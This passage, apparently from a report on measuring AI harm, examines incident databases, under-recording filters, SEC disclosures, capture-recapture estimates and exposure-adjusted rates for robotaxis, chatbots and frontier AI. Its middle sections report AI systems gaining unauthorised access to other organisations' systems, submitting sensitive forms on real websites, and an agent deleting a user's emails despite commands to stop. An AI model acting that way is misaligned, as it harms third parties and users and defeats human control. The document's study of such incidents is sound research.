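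The old figures also show that the Fordham University study used only part of the monitor, so the estimate of about 20 new entries a day, which relies on that study's total, is too high. For 2025, the OECD's own average of about 11 a day is more reliable.

Forecasts built on the old series have the same problem. Cebrian and colleagues extended it to 2030 and forecast about 1,000 incidents a month in their middle scenario and more than 2,500 in their worst. Their method, exponential smoothing, projects a series forward from its recent values. The OECD has since replaced those values, so the data no longer support the forecasts, though they may still turn out to be close.

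The old AIM series also grew much faster than the AIID. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the AIID's growth in 2024 at 56.4%, compared with the 104% that Zeng and colleagues found in AIM.

The AIID changes more gradually. Like Stanford HAI, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that incidents are added to past years later, so a recent year looks smaller than it will eventually be. If 300 incidents happened every year and the editors had found all of last year's but only 70% of this year's, a chart would show a fall from 300 to 210.

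This affects the 55% rise in AIID incidents between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 reports both give 233 incidents for 2024, so the later report probably reused the earlier figure. In that case, the 55% compares two early counts, each made a few months after the year ended. This is fairer than comparing a new count with one that editors have had an extra year to add to, but it would still overstate the rise if editors had become quicker at finding incidents.

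Researchers can make the same kind of comparison by saving a dated copy of the database each spring and counting only the previous year's entries. For AIM, they would also need to run the same classifier on every copy, because the OECD can relabel or remove entries from any year.

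## Which incidents never reach the databases

Incident counts miss harmful events that nobody records, and these omissions are harder to measure than the duplicates and false entries that inflate the counts, because there is no entry to check. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. The recording probability is an event's chance of passing all six.

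### Six filters

| Filter | What has to happen | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A scan-reading model misses a small tumour, and a year later the doctors assume the cancer is new |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | Share prices plunge, and investors blame economic news rather than trading software |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A bad demand forecast causes a short power cut, and the forecasting software later overwrites its log |
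| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A rail company pays an injured worker on condition that neither side discusses the accident |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper in Brazil covers a bus crash in Portuguese, and AIM's news feed does not include it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A study finds that triage software delayed care for older patients, but describes no specific event |

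These examples are invented, but the one about share prices has a real counterpart. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok point out in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* that the plunge in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024 is absent from AI incident records, although the International Monetary Fund has linked it to algorithmic trading. The omission may not be a mistake, because some trading algorithms follow fixed rules that few people would call AI, and an editor could reasonably conclude that prices would have fallen anyway.

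The chance of passing all six filters is a product:

**recording probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆**

Each *p* is the share of events that pass one filter, out of those that passed all the earlier ones. If 70% pass each filter, then of 1,000 harmful events, 700 remain after detection and 490 after attribution. The next three filters leave 343, 240 and 168, and only 118 events reach the database. The six filters together remove about 88% of the events, although each removes only 30% of those that reach it.

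Multiplying the pass rates also magnifies differences between types of harm. If 90% of events passed each filter, 531 of the 1,000 would reach the database, compared with 16 if 50% passed. Two equally common harms could therefore differ 34-fold in recorded events.

### Which harms get through

Harms are most likely to reach the databases when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, and when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. After a fatal robotaxi crash in California, for example, police attend, nobody doubts that the car was driving itself, and a regulator investigates.

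Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant knows only that the bank rejected them. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist investigates, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Discrimination cases that become public through lawsuits fall between these extremes, as do terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

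This bias affects comparisons within an industry as well as between industries. In finance, reporters are more likely to cover a scammer who uses a cloned voice to trick a company into transferring millions than a lending model that slightly overcharges thousands of people. A database could therefore make fraud look like the main AI problem in banking, even if unfair lending does more damage.

Some harms are too private or too widespread for incident reports to measure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 US users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had six individual cases for the same year. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They extended this figure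 to other chatbots and applied rough estimates of how often the replies were inadequate.

The two figures measure different things, since most of the 4 million conversations probably did not lead to an injury. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, incident reports capture almost none of this behaviour. For such harms, the researchers recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

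### What companies tell investors

Companies are often in the best position to report a failure. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that the developers and users of AI systems report too little. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for AI incidents in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. These filings are a useful test because companies can be liable for misleading statements in them.

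Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
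| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven disclosures in the first two rows mostly involved large financial losses or formal legal proceedings. They include reported costs of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. Only two of the 42 incidents that the researchers classed as severe are among the seven. To check their searches, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no further disclosures.

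Allmendinger and colleagues used a less strict test, checking whether a company had mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, even if it never mentioned the incident. They had company filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either period.

Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the first type of risk but not the second.

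Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both use the AIID.

A company that leaves an incident out of these filings has not necessarily broken the law. Securities rules cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad answer from a chatbot is unlikely to matter to the shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet. Companies may also disclose incidents elsewhere, such as on their own websites.

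Both studies start from incidents already in public databases, so they can't show how many events are missing. They do show that SEC filings would add very little to a count. Both studies also mostly cover technology companies. In the smaller study, Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, and the health insurer UnitedHealth accounts for three.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning that AI might fail doesn't report an incident that can be counted, and only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its warning with details about what had happened.

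### When the developer finds out late

Companies also can't disclose failures they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by the company's Claude models, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and does not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to.

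An organisation that received such a form would probably have had no reason to connect it with an AI company's tests. Anthropic could make that connection only after noticing what Claude had done. If Anthropic had never looked, the event would probably have stayed out of every database.

Anthropic took months to find a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline but were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that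 evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases of similar or greater severity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious case, though the review depended on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

Other developers also found incidents once they had a reason to look. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), they quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026. A database that dated these incidents by disclosure would show a sudden cluster, even though at least one of Anthropic's incidents had happened months earlier.

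These companies had detailed transcripts and staff who knew how to search them. A hospital or electricity company that buys an AI tool may have neither, so similar failures there could easily go unnoticed for longer.

### Looking for incidents outside the news

Researchers can avoid relying on press reports by collecting evidence directly from the people who use AI. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild* for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also included related behaviour, such as an AI system openly ignoring an instruction.

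The researchers searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, then a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left |
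|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

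The AIID held only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, which is good evidence that news-based databases miss a whole class of technical failures. But some of the missing incidents may not have belonged in the AIID. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and some of the behaviour may have caused no harm. A few posts may also be fake or exaggerated, despite the researchers' checks.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To test whether people were simply talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two broader measures. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, so incidents nearly tripled relative to the screened posts.

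This comparison makes it unlikely that a general increase in online discussion explains the whole rise, but it does not rule out wider use as a cause. Several new AI agents came out during those five months, and the study did not measure how many tasks people gave them. Users may also have become better at documenting failures. Because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, slightly better screenshots could have lifted many posts over the threshold.

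X's users include many technology professionals, and people who work with confidential data often can't post screenshots. The study therefore finds many failures of coding agents but is poorly suited to finding failures in hospitals or government offices.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when their registers of a disease are incomplete. One solution is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate the total:

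**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ overlap**

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of separate events on each list, and the overlap is the number of events on both. Suppose list A has 200 events, list B has 150, and 30 are on both. List A contains 30 of B's 150 events, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all events, its 200 events imply a total of 1,000. The two lists together have 320 different events, so about 680 are missing from both.

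The method assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AIID and AIM break this assumption because press coverage makes an event more likely to enter both. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events occur, the press covers 200, and each database independently records half of those. Each then has 100 events, with 50 in common, and the formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200. This is the number of events the press covered, so the estimate leaves out the other 800. Adding a third database based on the same news would not find them.

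Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If researchers recognised only 30 of the 50 shared events, perhaps because the titles differed, the estimate would rise from 200 to 333. They would also have to merge duplicates within AIM first, since the formula is based on the number of events rather than entries.

A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or a hospital's internal safety reports. But if the two lists cover different kinds of event, they will have little overlap and the estimate will be too high. This could happen when combining the AIID with the incidents from X, since the AIID tends to include newsworthy harm and the incidents from X tend to be technical failures that rarely make the news.

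### When missing events distort a trend

An incomplete database can still give an accurate trend. Leaving aside duplicates and false entries:

**growth in recorded events = growth in harmful events × growth in recording probability**

If a database records 5% of harmful events every year, and these events increase from 2,000 to 3,000, the number recorded increases from 100 to 150. Both rise by 50% because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods.

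A bias that changes over time distorts comparisons between years, and small changes across six filters compound quickly. If the share of events passing each filter rises from 70% to a little over 75%, the recording probability rises by about 55%, which matches the growth in AIID incidents between 2024 and 2025. Nobody has measured these shares for either year, so the AIID's growth alone cannot rule out a higher recording probability as the explanation.

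The overall probability that a harmful event is recorded can also change when the mix of harms changes, even if the probability for each type stays the same. Suppose a database records half of all robotaxi injuries but only 1% of unfair loan refusals. In a year with 100 injuries and 1,000 refusals, it records 50 injuries and 10 refusals, or 60 events. If refusals double the next year and injuries do not change, it records 70. Harmful events have risen by 91%, but recorded events have risen by only 17%.

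Counting each type of harm separately avoids this second problem, but journalists, companies or victims may still have become more likely to report a given type.

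## Dividing harm by exposure, with driverless cars as the example

Even a complete count of robotaxi injuries would not show whether robotaxis were becoming more dangerous, because they drive many more miles each year. Researchers need a harm rate, such as injuries per mile, to tell. Driverless cars are probably the easiest AI systems to calculate one for, since US companies have to report crashes to a federal regulator and the largest operator publishes its mileage. Vehicles' falling share of AIM entries doesn't show that they are getting safer, because it also depends on how much other AI news there is.

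### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their method from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports and populations of uncertain size. They begin with a "monitoring question" that has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For driverless cars, the subject is vehicles that can do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions. The opportunity is each million miles driven on US public roads, the risk event is an incident with injury or property damage, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

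Changing any part of the question can change the answer. Most crashes in the federal data involve only property damage, so counting only injuries would exclude them. Including driver-assistance systems, which need constant human supervision, would add millions of privately owned cars.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence for each:

- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
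- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into one estimate.
- Tier 3 is a range supplied by experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate at all, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The final result gets the lower of the two grades. This is a sensible rule, because an exact crash count divided by a guess at the mileage is still a guess. The change in the rate is then:

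**change in harm rate = change in harm ÷ change in exposure**

If harm doubles while exposure triples, the rate falls by a third. The direction of the two trends gives one of four "trajectories".

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
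| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Existing measures continue |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", covers trends that are too uncertain or too small to classify. To measure a trend's uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. For example, a factor of 1.5 on an estimate of 100 million miles means the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between about 67 million and 150 million. Software draws many random combinations from these ranges and calculates a probability for each label.

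The labels can mislead when read without the numbers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that total harm can grow quickly on a "mitigating" trajectory. They also say this trajectory suggests safeguards are working, but the arithmetic cannot show why a rate fell. Crashes per mile would also fall, for example, if a company sent more of its cars to quiet suburbs.

Mengesha and colleagues called two trends unclassifiable: wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error, and AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. For wrongful arrests, the AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, and the 2024 entries covered an estimated 15 to 71 arrests. But nobody keeps an inventory of facial-recognition searches by state and local police, and the survey data on how many jurisdictions use the technology stop in 2020.

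### Rebuilding the mileage estimate

The harm figures for driverless cars come from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, which recorded 537 matching incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that mileage rose 3.3-fold, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Reports per million miles therefore fell by roughly 42%, from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating, with a probability of 91%.

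The mileage is the less reliable half of the calculation. It comes from estimates by a trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, of the total distance driverless vehicles had ever covered on US roads. The total was 44 million miles in about June 2023, 70 million a year later and 145 million in May 2025. Interpolating linearly between these totals gives about 57 million miles by the end of 2023 and just over 113 million by the end of 2024. The difference, coincidentally also about 57 million, is the estimate for 2024.

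The association's figures stop in May 2025, so the researchers used Waymo's mileage to estimate the rest of the year. Waymo announced its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026, which implies about 170 million by the end of December 2025. This part of the estimate is sound, since Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, reports the company's own figure for that date as 170.7 million.

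To estimate the whole industry's miles from Waymo's, they needed Waymo's share of the total. A share of 49% implies an industry total of about 347 million miles by the end of 2025, and a share of 68% implies about 250 million. They used 300 million, roughly the middle, and subtracted the 113 million miles driven before 2025. The table shows the result for each share, and for the share at which the fall disappears.

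| Waymo's assumed share | Industry total to end of 2025 (million miles) | Miles in 2025 (million) | Reports per million miles in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 347 | 234 | 4.4 | −54% |
| Middle estimate | 300 | 187 | 5.5 | −42% |
| 68% | 250 | 137 | 7.5 | −21% |
| 77% | 221 | 108 | 9.4 | None |

(The middle estimate comes to 5.46, which the researchers give as 5.4.)

There is a fall with either of the shares that Mengesha and colleagues considered, but its size varies from a fifth to more than half. Both shares are also open to doubt. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it for mileage assumes that Waymo has as many reports per mile as everyone else. The 49% implies that Waymo had driven about 71 million miles by May 2025, but EVMagz gives its total as 96 million by the end of June. Even at its faster average pace in the second half of the year, Waymo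 would have needed nearly nine weeks to drive the extra 25 million miles. The 49% probably relies on a Waymo figure from earlier in the spring.

Waymo's share of the miles was also rising. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives the company's total as about 22 million miles to June 2024, the end of the data first published on its safety website. That was less than a third of the industry total at the time. A year later the share was between a half and two thirds. By December 2025 it could well have passed 68%, but it would have reached 77% only if other companies had added very few miles. These shares are rough, because Waymo's figures leave out trips with a human driver on board and the association's may include them. A fall of about 20% seems more likely than one of 42%, even before allowing for a change in the reporting rules.

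### What companies have to report

Companies file the crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names (106 in May 2026), and they can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation if they fail to report. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

Until 16 June 2025, the threshold for reporting driverless car crashes was very low. The law firm Buchalter (2023) summarised it as "any injury or property damage". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then raised it.

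| Crash involving a driverless car | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Reportable within five days |
| Less severe, with expected damage above $1,000 | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
| Less severe, with damage of $1,000 or less, and the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
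| Less severe, with damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the driverless car | Reportable | Not reportable |

NHTSA wanted to filter out minor collisions in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that answers public comments on the order, the agency explains that such "fender bender" reports rarely help it find defects. That is a good reason to filter them out, but doing so makes trends harder to measure.

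The amendment also reduced duplicates, because one report per crash is now generally enough unless another company has different information. According to the web page that accompanies the data (NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*), an identification number links reports of the same crash, but the number can be missing or wrong when a company leaves out details such as the vehicle's serial number. NHTSA also warns there that companies have sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as driverless ones, and the reverse.

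### How the new rules affect 2025

The narrower rules applied for more than half of 2025, so the count of 1,021 is too low for a fair comparison with 2024. The reduction in duplicates also lowers the 2025 count relative to 2024, unless the researchers had already removed them all, and they list duplicates among the limitations of their data. Both changes exaggerate the fall in the crash rate.

The size of the effect is unknown, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the shortfall in reports. Suppose 600 of the 1,021 reports date from after the change. If Waymo drove 68% of the miles, an unchanged crash rate would have produced about 1,290 reports in 2025, roughly 270 more than companies filed. To account for that gap, the new rules would have to have removed about 31% of the reports that companies would otherwise have filed after mid-June. With the middle estimate of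 mileage, they would have to have removed about 55%.

One of Waymo's statistics suggests that 31% is possible. On its safety website, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Many of these would have caused less than $1,000 of damage. But some would still be reportable because the Waymo car hit something, and the 41% also includes collisions from after the amendment. The amendment could plausibly explain the whole fall under the cautious mileage estimate, and a good part of it under the middle one.

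The 91% probability makes little allowance for this. Mengesha and colleagues used an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts, so they assumed that an error of more than about 10% was very unlikely. That assumption would be reasonable if the rules had stayed the same.

Limiting the comparison to more serious crashes would avoid most of the problem. In its data release notes, Waymo (2025) argues that the amendment makes counts of property damage impossible to compare with human crash rates, and says it will stop publishing that comparison. It expects the amendment not to affect counts of injuries and airbag deployments.

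This is clearly right for airbags but less clearly right for minor injuries. If a driver lightly rear-ends a robotaxi and its passenger complains of a sore neck but does not go to hospital, the wording of the new order does not seem to require a report. Companies may file one anyway, and the new form has a category for injuries without hospital treatment.

Either comparison would still need mileage, which NHTSA does not collect. NHTSA warns on its data page that one company could report more crashes than another simply because it drives more miles. In the 2026 notice, the agency declined to add mileage to the order, describing the programme as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

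### Figures for 2026

NHTSA's web page has crash data only up to 15 May 2026, so it has no full-year count for 2026 to compare with 537 and 1,021. Waymo's mileage data cover a longer period.

| Data up to | Waymo's total driverless miles (million) | Added since the previous row (million) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | about 22 | |
| June 2025 | 96 | 74 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 75 |
| March 2026 | more than 220 | about 50 |
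| June 2026 | 271.3 | about 51 |

Waymo drove about as far in the second half of 2025 as in the previous 12 months. Its total then grew by about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026. Some of those miles may have been driven earlier, because the March figure, from Waymo (2026), was the first to include Atlanta. Without Atlanta, the increase was 92 million miles. Waymo's mileage in the first half of 2026 was therefore between 23% and 35% higher than in the previous half-year. If its crash reports rose by less than that, its rate of reported crashes per mile fell. This time, the same rules applied in both periods.

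In its 2026 notice, NHTSA also estimates how much paperwork the order will create over the next three years, assuming about 5,425 reportable driverless crashes a year. That is more than five times the 2025 count. At the 2025 rate of 5.4 reports per million miles, it would correspond to about a billion miles of driving a year. The count could therefore rise this much without any increase in risk per mile, although it could also rise because the cars had become less safe.

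### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

To tell whether a robotaxi is safer than the driver it replaces, its crash rate has to be compared with that of people driving in similar places, because a fall in its own rate does not show this. Waymo's website reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles up to June 2026, 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about 182 such crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 1,023. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

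Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. The benchmark is a statistical match by area, although Quartz (2026) describes the humans in the comparison as driving "identical routes".

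The results vary a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar across cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The overall figure of 82% therefore depends heavily on the benchmarks for San Francisco and Atlanta. If those benchmarks are too high, perhaps because the weighting by area overcorrects, then the 82% is too high as well.

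Waymo's advantage remains under assumptions much less favorable to it. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's overall rate is also 66% lower than the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five. If the Phoenix benchmark is used without the adjustment, Waymo still has about half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

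Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404, but 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. A robotaxi has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind than over whether it runs a red light. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they are also the kind in which a minor injury could go unreported under the new rules.

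Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths, based on about three crashes compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. That is still impressive, but it is very weak evidence about deaths alone, which are rarer. Analysts quoted by Quartz raise the same concern about rare catastrophic crashes, and object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't show how safe the cars would be on freeways or rural roads, or how safe other companies' vehicles are.

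Outsiders can check part of this work. Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash, so researchers can find the same reports in NHTSA's files. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company for this openness, but that is not an endorsement of its results. Quartz reports that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. That collaboration is not an independent check, however, and one of the journal papers behind the method covered only 7.1 million miles. The mileage data come from Waymo, and no regulator publishes a figure to check them against.

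The benchmark is also an average across drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis would reasonably use that average, since it includes the kinds of drivers on its roads. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a comparison with safer drivers.

### Chatbots and one company's figures

Most AI systems have nothing like NHTSA's reports. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate both harm and exposure, and both estimates depend mainly on information from OpenAI.

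| US conversations | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| The chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The total number of harmful conversations grew, but the rate fell by a little under half. The new rate is about 0.57 times the old one (1.7 ÷ 3). Mengesha and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer, 0.55, is close to correct.

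The exposure estimate uses OpenAI's 0.15% figure for every month of both years, so its threefold rise reflects only growth in the number of users. It would miss any increase over those two years in how likely distressed people were to confide in chatbots.

The fall in the rate comes entirely from the last five months of 2025. The researchers assumed that 60% of replies were inadequate from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They based these shares on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. OpenAI published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes, and it had an interest in showing that its newer models were better.

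Other companies may not have improved at the same pace. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If 40% of conversations were on other chatbots and those had not improved, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%. That would still be a fall, but the estimate would again depend on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a probability of only 59% here, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

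### Incidents per use across all frontier AI

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile for the most advanced AI systems as a whole. No such data exist, so they built one index of incidents and another of usage, both starting at 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits about such systems, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series combine figures such as banned accounts, moderation decisions and reports of child sexual exploitation. The usage index covers ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which is given double weight.

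By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues tested this result by removing one or two series at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 resulting versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and the remaining company data had large gaps for 2023.

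This test shows that the result does not depend on any single series. It cannot correct for biases that several series share, or for a poor choice of what to measure. Trout and colleagues call the incident index weak. A banned account may represent a harm the company prevented, and a company that spends more on detection will ban more accounts. They also suspect that the AIID misses a growing proportion of incidents as AI failures become routine news, which would make the technology look safer than it is.

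The usage index may exaggerate the growth in exposure, which would also exaggerate the fall in the rate. Business spending on models grew 25-fold, but opportunities for harm did not necessarily grow as much. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question.

Only one of their comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The comparison covers a single year, and better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Its incident and usage data are still much better matched than those in the overall index, and it shows a far smaller change.

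Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive", which seems fair. Use of frontier AI has almost certainly grown faster than the number of recorded incidents. But an insurer's risk depends on the size of claims as well as the number of incidents per use, because a few very large claims can cost more than thousands of small ones. Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

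## Health care, finance and critical infrastructure: what sector records show

Regulators of hospitals, banks and telephone networks were collecting reports of failures long before the first AI incident database opened. Companies must file many of these reports by law, so they could reveal harms that AIM and the AIID miss. However, calculating a harm rate for AI requires records that show which failures involved AI, as well as data on how often the AI was in use. NHTSA's crash reports show whether AI was involved, but records in other sectors tend to be organized by type of event, such as a device failure or a data breach, regardless of the technology behind it.

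### How device failures reach the FDA

In the United States, software that looks for tumours on a scan or guides a surgeon's instruments generally counts as a medical device and is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must report a failure, and to whom.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either if it recurred |
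|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the manufacturer within 30 days |
| Hospital or other medical facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days (to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty |

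The deadlines run from the day the organisation learns of the event. Manufacturers have only five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Doctors' offices do not count as medical facilities under these rules.

The most important gap for AI is that hospitals have no general duty to report malfunctions. If a hospital's scan-reading software starts missing tumours, the hospital must report this only if it suspects the software contributed to a death or serious injury.

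The reports go into a public database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns users not to use the reports to calculate rates of harm, follow those rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports contain errors, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't show how often people use each device.

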